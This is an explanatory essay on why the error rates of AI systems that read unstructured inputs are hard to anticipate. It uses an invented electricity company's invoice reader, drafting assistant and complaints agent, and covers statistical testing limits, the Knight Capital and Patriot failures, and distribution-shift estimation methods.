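# Anticipating the errors of AI systems that face unstructured inputs and novel situations

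## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Anticipating the errors of an AI system means working out, before anyone relies on it, what kinds of mistake it will make and how often. Engineers have long done this for simpler machines by running them on test cases, counting the failures and building safeguards to match. A bank that knows how often its cheque reader misreads an amount can decide whether a second check is worth the money. Some writers on testing and safety argue that this practice fails for systems that take inputs nobody can list in advance, such as customers' letters, photographs or street traffic, because testers don't know which errors to look for.

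The example here is an invented company that sells electricity and uses AI in three places. One system reads suppliers' invoices, which arrive as electronic forms with fixed fields (supplier number, date, tax rate, amount), and approves them for payment. An assistant reads customers' letters of complaint and drafts replies, which a clerk corrects and sends. An agent, meaning a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, handles other complaints from start to finish. It reads the letter, looks up the account, works out compensation, pays it and closes the case.

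### The premises and where they come from

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can design controls only against errors they expect.
2. They can list and count the errors to expect only where they know the possible inputs.
3. Where inputs are unstructured, nobody knows the possible inputs.
4. Therefore nobody can design adequate controls in advance for a system that takes unstructured inputs, whether it supports a person's judgement or acts on its own.

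The argument is a reconstruction from several works, none of which states it in full. The premise about controls is close to ordinary engineering advice. *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (2023) recommends that developers identify types and sources of error while writing the requirements, and attach a plan of action to each. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use control theory to reach a similar position, that control depends on limits set beforehand unless a person judges in real time.

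The clearest source for the premise about known inputs is a robotics white paper, *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2015). Hager, Rus and colleagues write that engineers can usually test an automated system against all its inputs, or at least a representative set, and so guarantee the output. An autonomous system, by contrast, has to work where nobody can write an explicit rule for every situation.

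The closest early statement of the whole contrast is *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a report that the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the US Department of Defense. It begins with anti-lock brakes, which ordinary testing can handle because they compare one easily understood sensor reading with a threshold. Sparrow and colleagues argue that such testing stops working once a machine combines many sensors, builds an internal model of its surroundings and generates its own courses of action. The possible combinations of input, memory, mission and action then become too numerous and varied for any test programme to cover even a representative sample. Statistical sampling doesn't help either, because nobody knows the distribution to sample from. The combinations multiply even faster when humans and machines share the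 work, and when a machine learns after fielding, it is hard even to predict which states it could reach.

That is most of the argument, but Sparrow and colleagues were writing about military machines, not free text, and they attributed the difficulty of human-machine teams to the interaction between the two partners. They also did not conclude that assurance is hopeless. They point out that the military already fields explosives and propellants after analysis puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, even though no feasible number of tests could confirm a probability that low.

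*What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) is a later candidate for the source of the argument. Its abstract first claims that traditional control designs are proving inadequate for new AI technologies. But it then contrasts a stable mode of operation with an adaptive one, which is a distinction about learning rather than one between automated, augmentation and autonomous use.

### Three kinds of use

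An automated system, such as the invoice reader, carries out a predefined task on inputs of a known form. In augmentation, an AI system such as the drafting assistant informs or drafts a decision that a person then makes. An autonomous system, such as the complaints agent, chooses and carries out actions without approval for each one.

Usage varies a good deal. The data-industry publisher TDWI (2019) distinguishes the terms roughly as follows: automation replaces human decisions and action, while augmentation supports them. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) reserves "augmentation" for tools that help a doctor think, for instance by setting out several options with the consequences of each, and uses "assistance" for tools that give a recommendation to accept or reject. The drafting assistant would count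 as assistance by these definitions. The broader sense of augmentation covers both kinds of tool, since a person makes the decision with either.

### Structured and unstructured input

Structured input has fixed fields and value ranges. Unstructured input has neither: free text, images and open physical scenes are the usual cases.

Testers can't try every possible invoice, just as they can't try every possible letter. With 400 suppliers, three tax rates, 365 dates and ten million possible amounts (all illustrative numbers), the invoice form allows more than four trillion combinations. But its fields show a tester which differences are likely to matter. She can try zero, a negative amount, the largest permitted amount, a date in the wrong order and a supplier who has left the register, and have reasonable grounds for thinking that the system will handle €412.10 like €412.20. She has no such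 grounds with a letter, because one mention of a death in the family, halfway down the second page, changes what a decent reply looks like, and nobody has a list of all the remarks that could do so.

Human staff used to deal with such remarks without instructions. Sparrow and colleagues note that when machines take over cognitive work, testers must explicitly check for failures that human training and common sense used to prevent. Many of those failures never appeared in a specification because clerks didn't need to be told to avoid them.

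Data in fixed fields can still be false. TDWI gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, whose flight-control automation failed when a sensor sent faulty data. A sensor reading is about as structured as an input can be. But an engineer can list a faulty sensor as a possible source of error before the first flight, so the crash is evidence that people used their foresight poorly, not that such errors can't be foreseen.

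Sokol and colleagues apply "structured" to tasks, not inputs. A structured task has a single best solution, a semi-structured task has several workable ones, and an unstructured task has no universally accepted solution because the answer depends on preferences. Reading an amount from an invoice is a structured task with structured input. Settling a complaint involves free-text input, and two fair-minded managers may disagree about the right compensation and therefore about whether the agent made an error.

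### Error types and error rates

An error type is a kind of failure that people can describe and count, such as an unauthorised action. The invoice reader has few error types: a wrong amount, supplier or date, or the same bill paid twice. The assistant might promise a refund that company rules forbid, or answer a question the customer didn't ask. The agent can make all of these errors and can also pay the wrong person.

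Errors can always be listed if they are described coarsely enough. *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* sorts error sources into data, predictions, inputs, outputs and connected systems, and includes unexpected input from users as one entry. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, even lists what systems may do in conditions for which no adequate rules exist: fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. A designer can plan for a system that fails to act, for example by adding a timer that alerts a human, but "behaves erratically" gives much less guidance about which controls to build. The premise about listing errors therefore has to mean a list detailed enough to build controls from, and the detail needed will vary with the system.

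An error rate is the share of cases, drawn from a stated population of cases, in which an error occurs. Let $p(x)$ be the share of cases in the population with input $x$, and $e(x)$ the chance that the system errs on that input. The error rate is then

$$r=\sum_x p(x)\,e(x).$$

The error rate depends on the population of cases as well as on the software. Suppose the invoice reader gets 0.5% of domestic invoices wrong and 4% of foreign ones, because foreign suppliers write dates in a different order. If a tenth of the invoices are foreign, the error rate is 0.85%. If the company expands abroad and half of them are foreign, the rate rises to 2.25%, though the code is the same. A difference between the mix of cases tested and the mix met in use is called distribution shift. A novel situation is a case unlike those on which the system was trained and tested. It is a harder problem because the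 tester has no measurement of $e(x)$ for it.

The formula also shows that the premise that counting errors requires knowing the possible inputs is too strong if taken literally. The company could draw a thousand of last year's letters at random, let the assistant draft replies and ask experienced clerks to mark them. That would yield an error rate without anyone having listed the possible letters, but only for last year's letters. Sparrow and colleagues give the more defensible version of the premise, that the tester doesn't know the distribution of cases the system will face. This version also holds for next year's invoices if the company is about to expand.

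### Control and oversight

Control consists of measures that prevent or stop failures before or while a system acts. Oversight is the governance of a system, or review of what it has done, to detect, correct and discourage failures. The distinction follows Manheim and Homewood, who complain that policy documents use the two words interchangeably. A €200 cap on the agent's payments is a control, and so is the clerk's approval of drafts before they go out, provided she really assesses each one. A monthly review of closed complaints is oversight. Manheim and Homewood also put red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) under oversight, even when it happens before deployment, because somebody still has to add a control to address the flaws it finds.

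Whether something counts as oversight or control depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the system if it consists of the line alone, but is one of the system's controls if it includes both the line and the inspector. The same applies to the assistant and its clerk, and Manheim and Homewood ask only that the company write down which description it is using.

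A common control is to restrict the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to work. Automatic flight guidance, for instance, has specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. The invoice reader's domain can be defined just as clearly, as forms from registered suppliers only. The company might restrict the complaints agent to billing complaints, but then something has to read each letter to determine whether it is one, and that check has to handle the same unstructured input as the agent.

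### Input, autonomy and learning are separate

Comparing the invoice reader with the complaints agent makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the two differ both in what they read and in what they are allowed to do. Readers may also imagine that the agent learns as it goes, which would be a third difference. A system that differs from the invoice reader in one of these ways need not differ in the others.

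| System | Input | Approval of each action | Changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | One sensor reading | None | No |
| Invoice reader | Fixed fields | None | No |
| Invoice reader that updates itself from clerks' corrections | Fixed fields | None | Yes |
| Drafting assistant | Free text | A clerk approves | No |
| Complaints agent | Free text | None | No |
| Complaints agent that remembers past cases | Free text | None | Yes |

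Acting without approval does not by itself make a system's errors hard to anticipate. No driver approves each pulse of anti-lock brakes, yet Sparrow and colleagues see no new difficulty in testing them. Conversely, the drafting assistant takes no action, but its errors can still be hard to anticipate because its inputs are as open as the agent's. Autonomy does increase the number of possible errors and leave less time to catch them.

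*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, has a template with separate entries for inputs and outputs, level of autonomy and known failure modes. In its worked example, air traffic control, the inputs are mostly orderly (flight schedules, delays, aircraft data) and the AI can work completely autonomously. The failure modes still include resolving one conflict between aircraft in a way that creates another, which would be hard to predict from a list of input fields.

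An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after deployment through updates, learning or stored memory. A test result for such a system can go out of date even if the inputs stay the same. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) finds that "frozen" systems can be unpredictable too, because a tiny change in the input can produce an abrupt change in the output. It therefore rejects the common view that AI is unpredictable only because it adapts. Some frozen models also carry an internal state from one step to the next, so the same input can lead to different results. Switching off learning would therefore keep the company's complaints agent the same between tests, but would not make its errors foreseeable.

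### The dispute over the dividing line

Writers disagree about which of these differences separates automation from autonomy. Hager and colleagues tie automation to rules that engineers fix in advance for all anticipated inputs, so their criterion for an automated system is close to the argument's premise. By that criterion, an aircraft autopilot is automated.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), writing as a roboticist in *Cybersecurity AI*, draws the line between automation and autonomy differently. He says automation can also cope with complex surroundings, but an autonomous system shows "intelligent adaptation" to situations its designers never programmed. He also objects to calling a system fully autonomous when people still review its work. His example is XBOW, a system for finding security flaws whose makers called it fully autonomous, although their security team reviewed its reports before submission.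 He places today's most advanced systems at levels 3 and 4 on his scale from 0 to 5, and worries that buyers who believe the "fully autonomous" label will cut back human review just when they need it.

A third view comes from research on human-computer interaction. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) describe automation as deterministic and autonomy as non-deterministic. They see human-like cognitive abilities, such as learning and reasoning, as the essential difference. They acknowledge that the distinction is contested and that some of the abilities they compare might depend on future technology.

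Determinism seems the least useful of these criteria for anticipating errors. If a language model always gave the same reply to the same letter, it would be deterministic, but the company still couldn't predict how it would handle new letters. A program that picks invoices at random for audit is non-deterministic, yet its behaviour is easy to understand.

Hager and Mayoral-Vilches disagree less than they seem to, because they need the word for different purposes. Mayoral-Vilches wants to know how much supervision a product needs and whether it is labelled honestly, so it is reasonable for him to ask whether it adapts. The form of the input matters more for what a tester can know beforehand, as one of his own examples shows. An old-fashioned vulnerability scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches its stored signatures. He counts it as automation because it doesn't adapt, but the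 websites it will meet are as open-ended as customers' letters. Its makers can easily list its types of error (it flags something harmless, or it misses something dangerous), but they can't tell from its rules how often each will happen on sites they have never seen.

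## How is the error rate of an automated system estimated?

The invoice reader is the easiest of the electricity company's three systems to test, because a clerk can determine the right result for almost any invoice. To estimate the system's error rate, the company defines correct behaviour, lists the ways the system could fail, draws a sample of real invoices and counts the errors. It then calculates how far the true rate might be from the observed rate.

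### Listing what can go wrong

Testers need a specification before they can call anything an error. The invoice reader's specification might be to approve an invoice if the supplier is on the register, the amount matches the order and nobody has paid the bill already, and otherwise to pass it to a clerk. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguish verification, which compares the system's behaviour with its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification captures what people want. An invoice reader that pays every bill within the hour could pass verification but fail validation if the finance director wants to keep the cash until the due date. Kroll and Berzins add that machine learning systems often have no explicit specification, because their developers define the desired behaviour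 only through the training data and objective.

Engineers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis to turn a specification into a list of error types. A team asks how each component or step could fail, what would happen as a result, and how anyone would notice. The team usually also scores each failure for severity, frequency and ease of detection. For the step that reads the amount, the failure modes might include a shifted decimal point, the wrong currency, and a net figure in place of a gross one.

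Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a company paying the same bill twice, and works back to the conditions that would cause it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins conditions any one of which is enough. Paying twice requires a second copy of the invoice AND a duplicate check that misses it. If, for illustration, one invoice in 100 is a second copy and the check misses one invoice in 50, multiplying the two rates gives one double payment in 5,000 invoices. This assumes that the check works as well on real second copies as on other invoices. But suppliers who resend a bill may give it a new number, and a check that compares invoice numbers will miss nearly all of these renumbered copies.

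Both methods depend on what the team thinks of and concentrate on parts that fail, whereas systems-theoretic hazard analysis also covers unsafe interactions between parts that work as designed. Even if the list of error types is incomplete, clerks who check every sampled payment in full will also count any unlisted types of error that they recognise. The company needs the list mainly to tell clerks what to look for and to choose its controls.

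### Counting errors and giving an interval

Suppose the company has fixed the problem with foreign dates and draws 4,000 invoices at random from the past year. Clerks work out the right result for each without seeing the system's answer, and find that the system got 12 wrong (illustrative numbers, like all those for the invoice reader). The observed error rate is 0.3%. Another random sample of the same size could easily have contained 9 errors or 15, so the company also needs an interval around that estimate.

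If each randomly drawn invoice has a chance $r$ of producing an error, the number of errors $X$ in $n$ invoices follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}r^k(1-r)^{n-k}.$$

A 95% interval contains the values of $r$ that are reasonably compatible with 12 errors in a sample of 4,000, which here run from about 0.16% to about 0.52%. If the true rate were 0.16%, the sample would contain 12 or more errors only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.52%, the sample would contain 12 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. The 95% means that if many testers repeated the exercise, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

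A popular shortcut replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. Here it gives 0.13% to 0.47%, and the upper end is too low. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock use the shortcut only where they expect more than 30 failures, and suggest an exact interval below that.

The width of the interval can matter when deciding whether to buy a safeguard. If the company receives 50,000 invoices a year and each error costs €200 to put right, errors cost it between €16,000 and €52,000 a year. A second check that caught them all would clearly be worth buying at €10,000 but not at €60,000. At €30,000 the company can't tell, and might do better to pay for a larger sample first.

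Now suppose that the clerks check 3,000 invoices and find no errors at all. The observed rate is zero, but a system that errs once in 2,000 invoices would also pass this test fairly often. To find the upper bound, the company looks for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^{3000}=0.05, \qquad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

After $n$ cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The company can also apply the rule to a single type of error. If none of the 12 errors among the 4,000 invoices was a payment to the wrong supplier, the rate of that error is probably below 0.075%.

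### What the calculation assumes

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Drawing cases at random from the whole year satisfies this assumption, but testers often use whatever is available, such as all the invoices that arrived in March. If one large supplier changed its billing software that month, all 12 errors might come from that supplier and have the same cause. The interval would then be much too narrow, because the company has evidence about a few hundred suppliers rather than 4,000 independent cases.

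The sample must also represent the invoices that the system will process. A sample of last year's invoices does this only if next year's are similar. The system must stay the same too, including its code, its settings, the supplier register and the machines it runs on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. After a fix, testers have to run the program for a long time again to be sure that it is no worse.

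Finally, the clerks must recognise errors. If they notice only four errors in five, there were probably about 15 errors rather than the 12 they found. They may miss a whole type of error if they rely on the same faulty information as the system, such as a register that still lists a fraudulent supplier. The interval accounts for chance in which invoices were sampled, but not for any of these other problems, so checking more invoices of the same kind narrows it without making any of the assumptions more likely to hold.

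### Why rare failures cost so much to rule out

By the rule of three, showing that an error occurs less than once in a thousand cases takes 3,000 cases without that error, and showing that it occurs less than once in a million takes three million. If the cases are invoices and a clerk spends two minutes checking each one, the first test takes 100 hours and the second about sixty working years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to the standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors. They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 of them, and testers can rarely afford more than ten. Littlewood and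 Strigini show that such a strict requirement is reasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 airliners still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and the computer is only one of many critical systems on board.

Butler and Finelli allow one theoretical exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each test case in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same standard in about 1.3 years. The invoice reader seems to fit this exception, because the company could run years of old invoices through it overnight. But someone or something still has to judge each answer, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program.

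Kalra and Paddock did the best-known calculation of this sort, for self-driving cars. In 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, where people drive about 3 trillion miles a year. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile is about $1.09\times10^{-8}$. If a self-driving fleet had exactly this rate, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death would be $(1-1.09\times10^{-8})^n$. Setting it equal to 5%, as in the invoice example, gives

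$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. This is a minimum, since a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method. Good cars would also usually fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet twice as safe would have about a 22% chance.

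Measuring the death rate takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate it to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. They conclude that developers cannot establish the death rate by test driving before they release the cars. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already publishes comparisons for injury crashes, although its data covered only 96 million miles when CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) appeared.

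The website Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, because one crash can kill several people. The objection is sound, and deaths in the same crash are also not independent, but on the website's own figures the correction lowers the human rate by only about 8%, which raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell curve with small numbers of crashes, where it is inaccurate. That criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution.

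One way to estimate a system's error rate is to find and fix bugs until few remain, then extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system where this was already bringing diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and those that remain might each take thousands of years to appear.

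Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority's answer. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so several teams' versions tend to fail on the same ones. A second invoice reader from another vendor would therefore reduce the company's errors less than multiplying the two error rates suggests.

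Testers can also use prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with test results, to work out how much each contributes to confidence in a program. With no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who claims a million hours after such a test must more or less have believed that figure before it. Analysis can justify a strong prior belief, as with the explosives in Sparrow and colleagues' example, which the military accepts on that basis. Testers rarely have such grounds for software. A bridge engineer can assume that a beam which holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that testers can't rely on that kind of continuity in a program.

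None of this sets a single limit for all systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and denied ever having proposed one, though others often credited them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation and the automatic checking of answers could be trusted. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The error rate the invoice reader needs is well within the range that testing can feasibly check, since one in a thousand would be good enough for most accounts departments.

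### Fixed logic in unfamiliar conditions

A good test result may not be enough to establish an automated system's error rate, even if the system follows fixed rules on inputs of a known form. Two well-documented failures are evidence of this.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, used an automated program called SMARS to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. On 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the cause in detail. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In 2012 it wrote new code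 that reused the on/off setting that had formerly activated Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Seven servers handled the day's orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

The 212 orders were ordinary, but the assumption that the system stays the same failed, because one server in eight was running a different program from the one Knight meant to use. A previous record of correct orders, however long, would have given no warning. An error rate per order would also have been a poor guide to the loss, because each faulty order led to about 19,000 trades on average.

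But people could have foreseen this type of error. The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. A failure mode analysis that included the step "copy the code to eight servers" would very likely have listed "one server keeps the old code". Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which then began to run Power Peg too.

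Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the Knight case to illustrate a formula in which the expected loss is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm, times the size of the harm. Separating these factors is useful because a company can make a failure less likely to cause harm without making failures rarer, for example by halting a program whose outgoing orders exceed its incoming ones. But Srivastava and Sah's estimate that each of Knight's software installations had a 98% chance of failing isn't credible. They get it by assuming values for the other quantities and treating the loss on one disastrous day as the average over many installations, although a single accident is very little evidence of how often failures happen beyond showing that they can.

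The second failure was in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the soldiers fired in self-defence. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the contributory factors found by the inquiry included classification criteria that were too wide, weak rules for opening fire, and the failure of the Tornado's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the crew had no sign of this fault. The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from the wider network because its communications equipment had not arrived, not that the computer fired by itself.

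According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot's users expected heavy missile attacks, but the first thirty days of the war brought nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. To illustrate why this mix matters, suppose that a classifier recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. In a test with equal numbers of each, only about one alarm in 10,000 is false. With 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it raises about 9 true alarms and 4 false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms are false, although it is no worse at recognising either kind of object. Its overall error rate falls from about 0.5% to 0.01%, because friendly aircraft are the easier cases and now make up nearly all the inputs, so a tester who reported only that rate would miss the increase in the share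 of alarms that are false.

A fault tree for the shoot-down would have had an AND gate near the top, joining a wrong classification, a failed identification signal and a crew with incomplete information about the airspace. An analyst could have listed these beforehand, but their combined probability was harder to judge because it depended on how the army would deploy the battery. The army later required soldiers to engage aircraft in manual mode only, but Brookings reports that they still typically engage anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. An aircraft that the computer misclassifies as such a missile, as it did the Tornado, would therefore still be engaged in automatic mode.

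Littlewood and Strigini write that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They add that nobody knows how to convert a figure for one environment into one for another. An error rate for the invoice reader should therefore include its conditions: 0.16% to 0.52% for this version of the software with these settings, on electronic invoices from registered suppliers, in last year's mix of domestic and foreign bills.

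## Why does an estimate from familiar cases not carry over to novel ones?

A tester can use a simple formula to convert an error rate from one environment to another if they know how the mix of cases has changed and have tested every kind of case in the new mix. Littlewood and Strigini's remark that nobody knows how to do this is therefore slightly too strong. The electricity company can often meet both conditions for its invoice reader, but usually not for the assistant that drafts replies to customers' letters.

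### What a random sample of letters leaves out

Suppose clerks mark the assistant's replies to 4,000 of last year's letters, drawn at random (the company's numbers are again illustrative). The company gets a sound estimate of the error rate for last year's letters as a whole, but learns little about any one rare kind of letter. If a kind makes up one letter in 10,000, the chance that the sample contains none of it is $(1-0.0001)^{4000}$, or about 67%. If there are 500 such kinds, they together make up 5% of the post, and the sample will miss about 335 of them.

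The Good–Turing rule estimates how much of the post belongs to the missing kinds by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the size of the sample. About 134 of the 500 kinds would appear once, and 134/4,000 is 3.35%, which is the true share of the 335 missing kinds. If somebody can sort letters into kinds and the mix stays the same, the company can estimate how many letters are of untested kinds, but it still doesn't know how the assistant handles them.

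A larger sample would catch more of the rare kinds, but it could never include them all. Kroll and Berzins distinguish closed worlds, where the possible answers are limited in advance, from open ones, where they aren't. A system that recognises the staff allowed into a building works in a closed world, while one that has to identify any face works in an open one. They argue that a finite model can describe only a finite number of states, whereas the real world has no such limit. If the company introduces a new tariff in spring, last year's letters will contain no complaints about it, however many of them the clerks mark.

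### Converting an error rate to a new mix

Let $P$ be the tested mix of cases and $Q$ the new one, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the shares of input $x$ in each. The loss $\ell(x)$ is 1 if the system gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the average loss is the error rate. Writing $E_P$ and $E_Q$ for averages over the two mixes,

$$E_Q[\ell(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=E_P\!\left[\ell(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

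The tester keeps her old results but multiplies each one by $q(x)/p(x)$, the case's frequency in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old one. If a kind of case is five times as common in the new mix, each error on it counts five times. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) credits it to Shimodaira (2000) and Sugiyama and colleagues (2007).

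Suppose the invoice reader's old problem with foreign dates gave it error rates of 0.5% on domestic invoices and 4% on foreign ones. A typical sample of 4,000 would then have contained 18 errors on 3,600 domestic invoices and 16 on 400 foreign ones, or 0.85% overall. If half of next year's invoices will be foreign, each domestic error gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each foreign error a weight of 0.5/0.1. The weighted total is 10 + 80 = 90 errors, or 2.25% of 4,000. This is the correct rate for the new mix, and the clerks can calculate it without checking any new invoices.

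The estimate becomes unreliable if the new mix consists largely of cases that were rare in the test. If only four of the 4,000 invoices had been foreign, each would have a weight of 500, and a single error among them would raise the estimate by 12.5 percentage points. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that weighting can perform badly when the ratio varies a great deal, and finds that capping the weights makes results much more stable. However, a cap also makes the rare cases count for less than their true share.

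Weighting is harder with letters, since almost no letter arrives twice. The tester has to sort them into groups, such as bills, power cuts and moving house, and weight those instead. She then assumes that the assistant errs as often on this year's billing letters as on last year's, which may be false if more of them now come from people in debt. Kroll and Berzins point out that an arbitrary data set has no natural division into groups, so the tester has to rely on what she knows about the business.

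### Where the conversion fails

If $p(x)$ is zero, the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is undefined. The tester has no results to weight for those cases, so the weighted average omits them. If complaints about the new tariff make up 8% of this year's letters, the old results cover at most the other 92%.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) gives the reason as a theorem about probability. Data from the old setting determine the probability of an event, such as an error, only for inputs that the old setting can produce. For all other inputs, any probability is compatible with the data. No amount of old data can therefore determine an average that includes those inputs. An earlier version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), notes that some theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that the old cases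 overlap with the new ones.

To estimate error on new cases, Chen and Xia pair them with nearby old ones and measure how much the right answers differ. They can then put an upper limit on the error, provided that neither the model's output nor the loss changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs. This assumption can be reasonable for invoice amounts. For letters, it depends on what counts as near, since two complaints may share all but one sentence and still need different replies.

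Weighting also fails if the right answer for a given input has changed. The formula assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and right answers doesn't. Suppose the regulator cuts the deadline for refunds from 14 days to 10. If the assistant still promises a refund within 14 days, its reply to the same letter is now wrong. If the company knows about the new rule, the clerks can mark the old drafts again and then apply the weights. If it doesn't, it can't detect the change from the old marks or the text of the new letters.

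### A bound on the error in the new setting

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked out what a tester can conclude without assuming that the right answers stay the same. Their theory covers classifiers with two possible outputs. If the company wants to restrict the complaints agent to billing complaints, it needs such a classifier to decide which letters are about billing.

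Call this classifier $h$, the old letters $S$ (for source) and the new letters $T$ (for target). Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be its error rates on each, and let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers from which the developers chose it. Apart from a correction for sample size, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

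The error on the new letters is at most the error on the old ones, plus a measure of how much the two sets differ, plus a measure of how poorly the best single classifier fits both.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal H$, between how often the two disagree with each other on old letters and how often they disagree on new ones. The tester can estimate it without knowing the right answers, since she only has to see whether two classifiers agree. Ben-David and colleagues approximate such divergences by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier can hardly tell them apart, the divergence is small.

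The term that she can't estimate in this way is

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\right],$$

the lowest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves on the old and new letters together. It includes an error rate on the new letters, so estimating it requires somebody to supply the right answers for some of them. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls this term "non-estimable" when there are no labels from the new setting, and says that researchers simply assume it is low.

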